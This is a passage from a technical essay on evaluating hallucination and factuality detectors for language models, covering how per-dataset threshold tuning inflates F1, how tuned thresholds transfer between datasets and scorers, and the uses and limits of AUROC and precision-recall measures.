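Suppose a scorer has three possible thresholds and the same true and false positive rates on two datasets. "Supported" is the positive class, with a prevalence of 0.1 in one dataset and 0.9 in the other:

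| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy on both | F1 at b = 0.1 | F1 at b = 0.9 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.775 | 0.585 | 0.747 | 0.666 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.444 | 0.878 | 0.661 |
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.775 | 0.342 | 0.953 | 0.647 |

For balanced accuracy, the middle threshold is best on both datasets, so a separate threshold for each adds nothing. For F1, the best shared threshold is the strict one, with an average of 0.666. Using the strict threshold on the first dataset and the lenient one on the second raises the average by 0.10, to 0.769, without any improvement in the scorer or shift in its scores. On the second dataset, the lenient threshold's F1 is 0.953, barely above the 0.947 from accepting everything.

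The prevalences in this example are realistic. In the LLM-AggreFact test sets, the share of supported claims ranges from 23 percent in REVEAL to 90 percent in the CNN/Daily Mail summaries. Choosing a separate threshold to maximize F1 on each test set would adjust to these differences in prevalence as well as to differences in the scores.

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) measures how F1 changes with the threshold in a small test on a related task. Its citation checker, CiteVal, compares a cited work's title with the titles of real works, and the threshold sets how closely they must match. The researchers tried three thresholds on 115 citations they had checked by hand, with valid citations as the positive class. The published rates imply that 34 were valid.

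At a required match of 80 percent, the checker accepted 24 invented citations and rejected one valid one, for an F1 of 0.73. At 90 percent, it accepted 8 invented citations and rejected 3 valid ones, and F1 rose to 0.85. At 95 percent, it rejected 6 valid citations and had the same overall accuracy as at 90 percent, for an F1 of about 0.84. The researchers chose the 90 percent threshold on the same citations they used to measure F1. Luck still can't explain much of the gain, because they compared only three thresholds and there were 16 fewer false positives. They recommend retuning the threshold when someone adapts the tool.

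This comparison shows that changing the threshold alone can move F1 by 0.12, which is more than many papers claim for a new method. It covers only one dataset, so it doesn't measure what separate thresholds add across several.

### Who has the labels?

A company that summarises its own support calls and has had staff label a few hundred summaries can tune a threshold on those labels, just as an evaluator tunes one on a validation set. A result obtained with a per-dataset threshold on similar data is then a fair estimate of the performance the company can expect, as long as the evaluators did not use the test set to make any choices.

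The tuned result is too high for a developer who wants to add the same checker to a new product and has no labels, because labels were used to choose its thresholds. The fixed-threshold result is a better guide, but the midpoint may suit the new data less well than it suited the benchmark. A developer who relied on the tuned average for SummaC-Conv could badly overestimate how well it would perform, while for MiniCheck-FT5 it hardly matters which average they use.

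Lei and colleagues evaluate each model at its best threshold for each scenario because commercial services for checking grounded text, including those from Google and Amazon, now let customers adjust the threshold. They also think a single threshold may understate what a model can do. This is a reasonable argument if the question is how well a model could perform once its threshold is set well, but a customer still needs labelled examples to choose that threshold.

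The ten *MiniCheck* validation sets behind these results contain 15,080 labelled claims, more than the 12,949 in the test sets, and the smallest has 349. Few users would label that much data just to set ten thresholds. Fewer labels may be enough. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* used only 100, though it set just one threshold per detector.

Someone with thousands of labels could also use them to train the scorer, as Fabbri and colleagues did with validation examples. Even training on synthetic labels can help as much as tuning thresholds. *MiniCheck* fine-tuned AlignScore on about 14,000 synthetic examples, which raised its average balanced accuracy at the fixed threshold from 70.4 to 72.7 percent. Tuning AlignScore's thresholds on the human labels, without the fine-tuning, raised the average to 72.2 percent.

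A benchmark's datasets also don't correspond to anything a user can see. SummEval and FRANK both contain CNN/Daily Mail summaries, some by systems from the same generation, so a newspaper checking its own summaries can't tell which dataset they belong to. If the two datasets need different thresholds because one group of annotators was stricter, the newspaper first has to decide how strict it wants to be, and averaging the results from both thresholds doesn't help with that decision.

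### Comparisons with models that return only a verdict

A language model that answers "yes" or "no" in effect has a built-in threshold, which depends on its training and the wording of the prompt. An evaluator can't use a validation set to adjust this threshold the way they would adjust one on a score. If the evaluator tunes every other checker to each dataset, only the language model is tested without any adjustment for how strict the annotators were.

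*MiniCheck* avoids comparing tuned with untuned results by leaving language models out of its table of tuned results and comparing them with the other checkers at the fixed midpoint threshold. At that threshold, GPT-4 averaged 75.3 percent balanced accuracy and MiniCheck-FT5 averaged 74.7 percent. *FactCG* prints GPT-4o's results next to the tuned ones "for reference", which encourages readers to make the comparison that tuning distorts, though its appendix includes a fairer one. *SENTRA* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-written text, leaves methods that need a tuned threshold out of its F1 tables and scores the rest at 0.5, which it calls arbitrary.

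Evaluators can sometimes get a usable score from the language model instead. *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* (2024) asks GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 for a "Yes" or "No" and uses the log-probabilities of those words as the score. In *MiniCheck*, GPT-3.5 returned only verdicts, and its balanced accuracy was lower than MiniCheck-FT5's on all ten datasets. When the two were compared by AUROC on versions of the same ten datasets, GPT-3.5 scored higher than MiniCheck-FT5 on three (XSum, REVEAL and ExpertQA).

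The two measures aren't interchangeable, and the prompts and some of the data differ. Still, the contrast suggests that part of GPT-3.5's deficit came from its cutoff between "yes" and "no", which a tuned threshold could have corrected. This correction isn't available for models that don't expose token probabilities.

Asking a model for a grade instead of a yes-or-no verdict provides a threshold to tune, but it can lower accuracy. Tang and colleagues also had ChatGPT rate summaries from 0 to 100 or from one to five stars, and tuned a threshold for each dataset. On CNN/Daily Mail summaries by the newest systems, the two versions had balanced accuracies of 48.0 and 55.8 percent, compared with 66.2 for the plain yes-or-no prompt. On XSum they had 53.6 and 57.7, compared with 62.6. ChatGPT was then an early version, and current models may grade more consistently. But the results show that a tunable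 score helps only if it ranks claims at least as well as the verdict it replaces.

A fairer evaluation would use the validation labels to help adapt every checker to what a particular dataset counts as supported. The evaluator could tune a threshold for the scorers and add a few labelled examples, or the annotators' instructions, to the language model's prompt.

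## Using a tuned threshold on other datasets

Someone without labels for a new dataset can borrow a threshold that worked elsewhere. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, moving a threshold between two similar datasets lowered F1 by at most 0.049, while moving it between scorers lowered F1 by as much as 0.490. Accepting everything would often have given about the same F1 as the threshold moved between datasets, so the small loss there is limited evidence that thresholds transfer well.

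### Three changes that can spoil a threshold

A threshold tuned on one dataset can fail on another because the new data has a different prevalence, because the scores within each class have shifted, or because the threshold was tuned for a different scorer.

A change in prevalence alone can substantially lower F1. In the three-threshold example from the previous section, the lenient threshold is best when 90 percent of claims are supported, but when only 10 percent are, its F1 is 0.342, compared with 0.585 for the strict threshold.

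Scores for correct or incorrect answers can shift with the topic, the length of the text or the generating model. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect numerical answers about multiplication, historical dates and word counts. One of their scores measures how much each token attends to itself. For the largest errors, its AUROC was 0.86 on multiplication, 0.75 on history and 0.65 on counting, but only 0.60 on all three together. Typical scores differed so much between topics that a correct answer on one could score about the same as a wrong answer on another, and a shared threshold cannot correct for this difference.

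They then compared each answer's score with the scores of copies in which they had slightly changed the number. For the smallest errors, this raised the AUROC on the combined topics from 0.55 to 0.89. The original score reached at most 0.71 on any single topic, so the comparison must have added information about the answers as well as removing differences between topics.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, moved the thresholds themselves. They tested 19 methods that score how uncertain a language model is about its answer. For each method, they used 500 labelled answers to find the threshold that catches a chosen share of the hallucinated ones, then measured the share it caught among 1,000 test answers. They repeated this for every target from 0 to 100 percent and averaged the gaps. These are some of the average gaps for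 Llama 3 8B's answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Method | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eccentricity (agreement between samples) | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| Semantic entropy (variety of meanings in samples) | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| P(True) (the model's own check) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
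| INSIDE (internal activations) | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |

A gap of 0.255 means that the share of hallucinated answers the threshold caught differed from the intended share by 25.5 percentage points on average. These gaps are in recall, so they don't convert into a loss of F1. Recall here is computed only on hallucinated answers, so a different prevalence can't explain the gaps, and those answers' scores must have shifted.

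Only four of the 19 methods had a gap below 0.10 in every test. The largest gap, 0.395, came from applying LARS's TriviaQA threshold to GPT-4o mini's answers on GSM8K. LARS is a small trained model whose training data included both datasets, so training a scorer on several datasets doesn't guarantee that one threshold will suit them all.

A change of generating model can have the same effect. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tests conformal filtering, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold and removes claims that score below it, so that the remaining claims meet a factuality target. When the threshold was set on GPT-4 claims labelled by humans, filtered answers from Qwen3-4B could miss the target, especially on maths problems. Filtering with some entailment scorers still met the target, but only by discarding many more true claims.

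In practice, prevalence and scores often change together. The same researchers replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with convincing false ones, and factuality dropped sharply. This made false claims more common, and the added ones probably also scored higher than ordinary errors would. Adding enough false claims to the labelled examples brought factuality back to the target, but the new threshold was so strict that many more answers had no claims left.

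### Moving a threshold between two sets of long answers

Bouchard and colleagues measured the loss in F1 directly, using answers by Llama 4 Maverick on two datasets. One consists of biographies, and the other, STEM-Geo, asks for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They tested 7,972 claims from the biographies and 9,842 from STEM-Geo, and separately tested 2,701 whole sentences from the biographies and 2,226 from STEM-Geo. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each claim or sentence as correct or incorrect by comparing it with Wikipedia.

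They tested the scorer with the best AUROC from each of six families, three for claims and three for sentences:

- Claim entailment and sentence entailment estimate how strongly other sampled answers support the text.
- Claim centrality works like the PageRank score described earlier, with a different measure of how central a claim is.
- Matched sentences compares a sentence with the most similar sentence in each sampled answer.
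- Claim questions and sentence questions turn the text into questions and check whether the model's repeated answers agree.

They split each dataset in half and searched a grid from 0 to 1 on one half for the threshold with the best F1. They then applied that threshold to the other half and to the test half of the other dataset. They don't name the positive class, but the results are consistent with it being "correct". In the table below, the rows for accepting everything are calculated from the share of correct claims or sentences in each full dataset.

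| Scorer | Biographies, own threshold | Biographies, borrowed | STEM-Geo, own threshold | STEM-Geo, borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim entailment | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Claim centrality | 0.847 | 0.827 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| Claim questions | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| *Accept every claim* | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Sentence entailment | 0.625 | 0.576 | 0.699 | 0.681 |
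| Matched sentences | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.699 | 0.666 |
| Sentence questions | 0.605 | 0.598 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| *Accept every sentence* | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.702 | 0.702 |

Using a threshold tuned on the other dataset lowered F1 by an average of 0.012 for claims and 0.022 for sentences. The largest losses were 0.028 for claims and 0.049 for sentences. Bouchard and colleagues conclude that users can tune a threshold in one domain and apply it in another "with minimal performance loss", provided they keep the same scorer.

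The baseline rows, which show F1 when every claim is accepted, weaken that conclusion. Five of the twelve thresholds tuned on their own dataset clearly beat the baseline, but only two of those tuned on another dataset did. All five were on biographies. On biography claims, tuning the entailment scorer's threshold raised F1 by 0.026 over the baseline, and using a threshold from another dataset eliminated that gain. The claim-questions scorer lost no F1 when its threshold came from another dataset, but its F1 matches the baseline in every column, so its thresholds probably accepted nearly every claim on both datasets.

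The largest loss has a similar explanation. On STEM-Geo, the best thresholds for sentence entailment and matched sentences appear to have accepted almost every sentence. They then did the same on biographies, which is probably why both scorers got exactly 0.576. This is slightly below the baseline of 0.583, but the baseline comes from the full dataset, and the test half could easily contain slightly fewer correct sentences. The loss of 0.049 is therefore about what the entailment scorer had gained over accepting everything.

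The test was also mild, because both datasets used the same generating model, question style and labelling method, and the share of correct claims was similar, at 68.6 percent for biographies and 73.4 percent for STEM-Geo. The results are weak evidence of how well a threshold would transfer from summaries to legal citations, for example, or from one language model's answers to another's.

### Moving a threshold between scorers

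In a second test, Bouchard and colleagues kept the dataset the same and moved the threshold from one scorer to another. Each cell below gives F1 on biographies and then on STEM-Geo. For claims:

| Threshold tuned on | Applied to entailment | Applied to centrality | Applied to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.840 / 0.844 | 0.817 / 0.844 | 0.815 / 0.844 |
| Centrality | 0.757 / 0.756 | 0.847 / 0.843 | 0.811 / 0.843 |
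| Questions | 0.839 / 0.789 | 0.817 / 0.844 | 0.814 / 0.844 |

And for sentences:

| Threshold tuned on | Applied to entailment | Applied to matched sentences | Applied to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.625 / 0.699 | 0.586 / 0.699 | 0.576 / 0.699 |
| Matched sentences | 0.625 / 0.699 | 0.601 / 0.699 | 0.576 / 0.699 |
| Questions | 0.403 / 0.392 | 0.312 / 0.209 | 0.605 / 0.700 |

For claims, the worst swap of thresholds between scorers lowered F1 by 0.088. For sentences, using the questions scorer's threshold on matched sentences lowered F1 by 0.289 on biographies and by 0.490 on STEM-Geo, to 0.209. An F1 that low is possible only if the checker accepted about one in eight of the correct sentences. Bouchard and colleagues conclude that changing the scorer requires tuning the threshold again on labelled data.

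Applying the questions scorer's threshold to entailment scores lowers F1 more than the reverse. The questions scorer gives fairly high similarity scores even to loosely related answers, so its best threshold is probably high too. Entailment scores are often much lower, so the same threshold rejects most sentences. A low entailment threshold accepts nearly everything from the questions scorer, which lowers F1 by only 0.029 on biographies and 0.001 on STEM-Geo. That threshold is just as useless for finding errors, but F1 for "correct" barely drops when a checker accepts everything. A small loss of F1 therefore doesn't show that a threshold suits the new scorer.

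Using one scorer's threshold for another sometimes worked by chance. With the claim-questions scorer's threshold, claim entailment had an F1 of 0.839 on biographies, almost the same as with its own threshold, but only 0.789 on STEM-Geo.

### Domains with very different hallucination rates

The transfer test in *HalluScan* involves much larger differences in prevalence. Four small language models answered 50 questions in each of three domains. "Hallucinated" is the positive class, and its prevalence was 2.5 percent in the commonsense domain (5 of 200 answers), 74 percent in the open-domain questions and 93 percent in the scientific domain (186 of 200). For each of six detection methods, the threshold maximised F1 in one domain and then served in all three. These are the averages over the six methods, with the F1 from flagging every answer added for comparison:

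| Threshold tuned on | Commonsense (2.5%) | Open-domain (74%) | Scientific (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Open-domain | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Scientific | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| *Flag every answer* | 0.049 | 0.851 | 0.964 |

Thresholds from the open-domain and scientific questions give F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.85 when swapped between those two domains, and 0.06 on the commonsense questions. Flagging every answer, which requires no detector, produces almost the same pattern (bottom row). In the scientific domain, it scores 0.11 higher than the borrowed threshold's 0.85, so that score is not evidence of a successful transfer. In the commonsense domain, it also scores about 0.06, which suggests that the borrowed thresholds flagged most of the correct answers too.

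Although the transferred thresholds failed on commonsense questions, at least one detector could still recognise hallucinations there. The detector that checks whether repeated answers agree had an AUROC of 0.932 in that domain. A suitable threshold could probably have used that ranking, but one tuned where most answers are hallucinated could not. Thresholds tuned on commonsense questions were too strict when applied elsewhere. A single detector with an F1 of 0.39 in the scientific domain would catch only about a quarter of the hallucinated answers.

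Even the thresholds tuned on the scientific domain averaged only 0.85 there, which is oddly low. A search that includes a threshold flagging everything should reach at least 0.964 on its tuning data and stay close to that on similar data. Perhaps the search left out that option, or one method failed and lowered the average. The average would be 0.85 if five methods flagged everything and the sixth had an F1 of 0.28.

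The study supports only broad conclusions. Its language models have between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may make different kinds of errors. The 0.19, the 0.06 and the AUROC of 0.932 all depend on the only five hallucinated commonsense answers, which all came from one model, SmolLM2. The domains also differ in more than prevalence, since the commonsense questions are multiple choice. *HalluScan* recommends choosing a threshold for each domain on labelled data from that domain, which is sensible even if the exact F1 scores are unreliable.

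### Adjusting a threshold without new labels

*Lev-3B* (2026), a paper on models that detect anomalies in computer logs, chose the threshold with the best average F1 on three log systems and applied it to a fourth, HDFS, with 115,013 sessions. F1 for the "anomaly" class was 28.4 percent, compared with 43.3 percent at a fixed threshold of 0.5. A user with plenty of unlabelled text might try to correct a tuned threshold by looking at how the new scores are distributed.

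They then shifted the threshold to match the distribution of the unlabelled HDFS scores. The full adjustment lowered F1 further, to 18.2 percent, and the most cautious versions only came within 0.3 points of the F1 at a threshold of 0.5. For Jev, another model in the comparison, adjusting the threshold roughly doubled F1, but to no more than 11.9 percent.

Determining why the distribution of scores has changed on a new dataset requires labels. If more claims score low than before, the new data may contain more unsupported claims, or the scorer may be giving lower scores to supported ones. Lowering the threshold is appropriate in the second case, but in the first the low scores are right and don't by themselves justify lowering it.

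### Telling a change in prevalence from a worse scorer

With a labelled sample from the new dataset, the evaluator can compare the true positive rate, the false positive rate and AUROC with their old values. None of these depends on prevalence, because each rate is calculated from one class and AUROC from pairs with one example from each class. In a constructed example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), repeating every negative example 99 times lowered the prevalence from 50 to 1 percent and left AUROC at 0.866.

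Suppose a checker had an F1 of 0.80 on a balanced dataset, and someone uses it with the same threshold on three new datasets where only 10 percent of claims are supported:

| Dataset | Prevalence | TPR | FPR | F1 | F1 re-weighted to b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| New A | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| New B | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
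| New C | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.71 |

On dataset A, both rates are unchanged, so the whole drop in F1 comes from prevalence. A stricter threshold might still raise F1, because the best threshold for F1 also depends on prevalence. On dataset B, both rates have risen. If AUROC is the same as before, the scores have moved up relative to the threshold, and choosing a new threshold should help. On dataset C, the checker accepts fewer supported claims and more unsupported ones. Moving the threshold could not cause both changes, so the scorer separates the classes less well, at least around that threshold. F1 alone is not enough to distinguish B from C.

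The last column re-weights F1 to a common prevalence, the correction described earlier. A formula from Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, does this from the counts by multiplying the false positives by a weight w, where b₀ is the reference prevalence:

w = b(1 − b₀) / (b₀(1 − b))

F1 at b₀ = 2TP / (2TP + w · FP + FN)

If dataset A has 1,000 claims, 80 are true positives, 180 are false positives and 20 are false negatives. For b₀ = 0.5, w is 1/9, so the 180 false positives count as 20 and F1 is 160 / 200 = 0.80. Siblini and colleagues had fraud detection in mind, where the share of fraudulent payments can change tenfold from one day to the next. In a simulation with a million points, ordinary F1 fell as positives became rarer, while the re-weighted version stayed nearly level. When they made the scorer's task harder, the re-weighted version fell,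 as it should.

However, re-weighting isn't enough to detect a misplaced threshold. Dataset B has the highest re-weighted F1 in the table, even though 40 percent of its unsupported claims pass the threshold. At the real prevalence, this gives about four false positives for every true positive.

Results from Bouchard and colleagues show that a scorer can have a higher F1 on the dataset where its AUROC is lower. Claim entailment's F1 at its own threshold was 0.844 on STEM-Geo and 0.840 on biographies, but its AUROC was 0.67 on STEM-Geo and 0.79 on biographies. The threshold on STEM-Geo seems to have accepted nearly every claim. Doing that at the biographies' prevalence would give an F1 of only about 0.81, so re-weighting puts the two datasets in the same order as AUROC does.

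The drop in F1 that Solkhan and colleagues found in cough detection is more like the case of dataset B. Their threshold accepted a detected cough if its distance from the reference recordings was below 39.5. On the test set, genuine coughs averaged a distance of 44.7 and false alarms 63.4, so the threshold probably rejected most of both. AUROC was still 0.86, so the distances separated the two groups well, and a higher threshold would have recovered much of the lost F1.

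These comparisons, like choosing a threshold, need enough examples of both classes. *HalluScan* has five hallucinated commonsense answers, so one answer changes the true positive rate by 20 percentage points. Re-weighting to a common prevalence doesn't reduce this uncertainty. An evaluator who has enough labels to diagnose the problem can also use some of them to choose a new threshold.

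## Measures that need no threshold

Evaluators can avoid choosing a threshold by measuring how well a scorer ranks the claims. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn supported claim scores higher than a randomly drawn unsupported one. AUROC is a good way to compare rankings, but two scorers with the same AUROC can have very different F1 scores. A user also can't work out from AUROC where to put the threshold.

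### The ROC curve and the area under it

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the strictest threshold accepts nothing, to the top right, where the most lenient accepts everything.

The ten claims ranked earlier had the labels 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, from the highest score to the lowest. As the threshold drops, each supported claim it passes moves the curve up by 0.2, and each unsupported claim moves it right by 0.2. Every step to the right adds a column to the area under the curve. The five columns have heights of 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, so

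AUROC = 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 + 1) = 0.80

Counting pairs also gives 0.80. Pairing each of the five supported claims with each of the five unsupported ones makes 25 pairs. The first two supported claims each outrank all five unsupported ones, the next two outrank four each, and the last outranks two, so 20 of the 25 pairs are in the right order.

A tied pair counts as half, as in the formula in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025). The coarse grader from earlier, which gave the same ten claims whole grades from 1 to 5, therefore gets 19.5 out of 25, or 0.78.

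AUROC requires no threshold search, so it avoids the upward bias of a tuned F1. With random scores on ten claims, the best F1 averages 0.721, while AUROC averages exactly 0.5. AUROC can still be high by chance on so few claims, since 19 of the 252 possible arrangements of true and false claims, or about one in 13, give a value of at least 0.80.

A detector can also reach a high AUROC by picking up on something other than factuality, such as wording that happens to go with the label. *PARALLAX* (2026) checks its AUROC values above 0.85 with a bootstrap interval, with shuffled labels, and against a baseline that uses only the answer's text. A detector that barely beats that baseline may be relying on such wording.

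### The TRUE study and the case against correlations

Many earlier papers tested factuality scorers by system-level correlation, which measures whether a scorer's average score for each text-generating system rises with the average human judgment of that system. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 scorers on 11 datasets, argues that such correlations don't show how well a scorer judges single examples.

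Suppose three systems produce summaries that are supported 60, 70 and 80 percent of the time, and a scorer gives each summary a score equal to its system's rate (0.6, 0.7 or 0.8). The scorer's system-level correlation is perfect, but its scores don't distinguish supported from unsupported summaries by the same system.

The researchers converted all human labels to "consistent" or "inconsistent" and reported AUROC for each dataset. AUROC measures judgments of single examples and requires no decision threshold. It also doesn't depend on prevalence, so it suits datasets whose share of consistent texts ranges from 10.2 to 81.6 percent. Because there was no threshold to tune, they could report their main results on the development sets.

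An entailment model had the best average AUROC, 81.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, followed by SummaC-ZS with 81.4 and Q², a question-answering checker, with 80.7. The next best scorer had 72.2. Averaging the top three scorers' scores for each example raised AUROC to 86.0, which suggests that the three make different mistakes. *TrueTeacher* (2023), a paper on training scorers with labels from a language model, later used the same measure on TRUE's summarisation datasets.

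TRUE still needed thresholds to report accuracy and to find examples that the three best scorers had misclassified. Where a dataset had separate development and test sets, TRUE tuned a threshold on the development set and reported accuracy on the test set. The human label was wrong in 35 of 80 examples that all three scorers misclassified, compared with 10 of 100 examples drawn at random.

*DECK* (2026) sorts hallucinations by how different detectors respond to them. It measures each detector by AUROC, but it too has to set thresholds to determine which hallucinations one detector catches and another misses. It uses the threshold with the largest gap between the true and false positive rates, which also maximizes balanced accuracy. The stated reason is that thresholds tuned for F1 collapse on imbalanced data.

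Correlation is still useful when the human ratings are graded. If annotators rate summaries from 1 to 5, a rank correlation over individual summaries is higher when a scorer ranks a 4 above a 2, a difference that may disappear once the ratings become yes-or-no labels. But a user can't work out from a correlation of, say, 0.6 how many false claims the scorer will miss.

### AUROC in recent hallucination research

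Much work on hallucination detection now uses AUROC as its main measure. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, use it to compare 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with "hallucinated" as the positive class. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), which compares detectors across languages, uses AUROC because it needs no threshold and handles class imbalance.

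Other papers report it alongside measures that need a threshold. *HalluScan* adds F1, and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds accuracy and F1. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) also adds F1, but doesn't give the threshold in its description of the measures.

Studies of model uncertainty often use the prediction-rejection ratio instead, which measures how much the remaining answers improve as a system discards its least certain ones. The choice between the two measures seems to matter little, since *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that they rank methods almost identically and cites rank correlations of 0.9 to 0.98 from earlier work.

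Even when a measure needs no threshold, the labels it uses can depend on one. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines the practice of labelling an answer as hallucinated if its word overlap with a reference answer, measured by ROUGE-L, falls below a cut-off such as 0.3. The researchers replaced these labels with a language model's verdicts, which agreed much better with human judgments. With the new labels, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches.

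The paper gives this as a drop of 45.9 percent, but that figure is relative to the lower value. Relative to the original AUROC, the drop is 31 percent. With overlap labels, the best detector was eRank, which uses the model's internal activations, with an AUROC of 0.925. With the new labels, semantic entropy was best at 0.729, and eRank fell to 0.678.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) explains how correctness labels can favour one detector. A correct answer in unusual words may get a high uncertainty score and also overlap too little with the reference to be labelled correct. The detector then gets credit for flagging a correct answer as an error.

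### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. Evaluators often estimate the area under the curve with average precision, the mean of the precision values at each supported claim in the ranking. For the ten claims, these values are 1, 1, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.625, which average 0.835.

Unlike AUROC, this area depends on prevalence. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes precision as

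precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR / r)

where r is the number of positives for each negative. Suppose every unsupported claim in the ranking appeared nine times, so that prevalence fell from 0.5 to 0.1. The ROC curve would stay the same and AUROC would still be 0.80. Average precision would fall to 0.543, and the best F1 would fall from 0.80 to 0.571, at a stricter threshold that accepts only the top two claims.

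A scorer that ranks at random has an area under the precision-recall curve about equal to the prevalence, so the area can be high even when the ranking is poor. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tested a detector called RadFlag on answers by several models that interpret medical images. For MedGemma-4B, 76.5 percent of the answers were hallucinated, and RadFlag's area was 73.05 percent, slightly lower than random scores would have achieved. Its AUROC was 37.03 percent, which means that it usually ranked hallucinated answers below correct ones. For Lingshu-32B, AUROC was higher, at 45.28 percent, but the area was only 39.34 percent because fewer of the answers were hallucinated.

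Every point on a precision-recall curve has an F1, and some evaluators summarise the curve by the highest one. If the curve comes from the test set, this "maximum F1" is the test-selected F1 described earlier, since finding it means choosing a threshold with the test labels.

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, object to a similar shortcut, building an ideal curve from the best points on the test data. They recommend choosing thresholds on tuning data and then plotting the test results at those thresholds.

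McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that class imbalance is the wrong reason to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), although researchers often recommend it for imbalanced data. AUROC and AUPRC weight ranking mistakes differently. Swapping two neighbouring claims that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises AUPRC more near the top.

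In the ten-claim ranking, swapping the third and fourth claims raises AUROC to 0.84, and so does swapping the seventh and eighth. Average precision rises to 0.885 with the first swap but only to 0.853 with the second. Average precision is therefore more useful than AUROC for someone who will act only on the highest-scoring claims, whatever the prevalence.

### Equal AUROC, different results

Consider two scorers with opposite strengths. Scorer A gives 60 percent of supported claims a higher score than any unsupported claim, and ranks the rest at random among the unsupported ones. Scorer B gives 60 percent of unsupported claims a lower score than any supported claim, and ranks the rest at random among the supported ones. The table shows how they compare, with "supported" as the positive class:

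| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best F1 at a prevalence of 0.1 | 0.750 | 0.357 |
| Best F1 at a prevalence of 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.978 |
| Supported claims accepted if at most 5% of unsupported claims may pass | 62% | 12.5% |

A is the better choice for obtaining a clean set of claims, while B is better for removing errors without losing any true claims, because it can reject 60 percent of the unsupported claims and keep every supported one. At a prevalence of 0.9, A's best F1 is no higher than the F1 from accepting every claim.

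AUROC does not show this difference because it gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 1, including rates that no user would tolerate. Evaluators can compute the area over a limited range instead. For false positive rates up to 5 percent, the average true positive rate is 0.61 for A and 0.06 for B. But they then have to choose the range, which requires some idea of how people will use the scorer.

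The scorer with the higher AUROC can be much worse for a particular purpose. In an example by Davis and Goadrich with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, two rankings have AUROCs of 0.813 and 0.875, but the areas under their precision-recall curves are 0.514 and 0.038, respectively. The first ranking has the larger area because it puts more than half of the positives near the very top. Davis and Goadrich also prove that if one ROC curve is never below another, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's, so such conflicts can occur only when the ROC curves cross.

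### Judges that only say yes or no

A judge that returns only a verdict has a single true positive rate and a single false positive rate, so it gives one point instead of a curve. Joining that point to the two corners with straight lines gives an area of

½ × (TPR + 1 − FPR)

which is the judge's balanced accuracy. A judge that accepted the top eight of the ten claims would therefore have an AUROC of 0.70, even if it had privately ranked them as well as the scorer with 0.80. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends comparing language model judges by balanced accuracy in the first place, partly because it doesn't change with prevalence.

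AUROC favours a graded scorer over a judge that gives only binary values. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.874 to 0.900 for its detector on four benchmarks, 0.04 to 0.09 above the strongest competing judge on each. The judges gave only binary values, and the paper treats this as a real difference in capability.

The format alone could account for most of that lead. If the detector's scores followed normal distributions with equal spread in both classes, an AUROC of 0.90 would correspond to a best balanced accuracy of about 0.82. Reducing the scores to yes-or-no verdicts would then lower the detector's AUROC by about 0.08, even if the underlying scores still ranked the examples in the same order. Graded scores help a user who can tune a threshold, but these results don't show that the detector makes better yes-or-no decisions.

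### No help in finding the threshold

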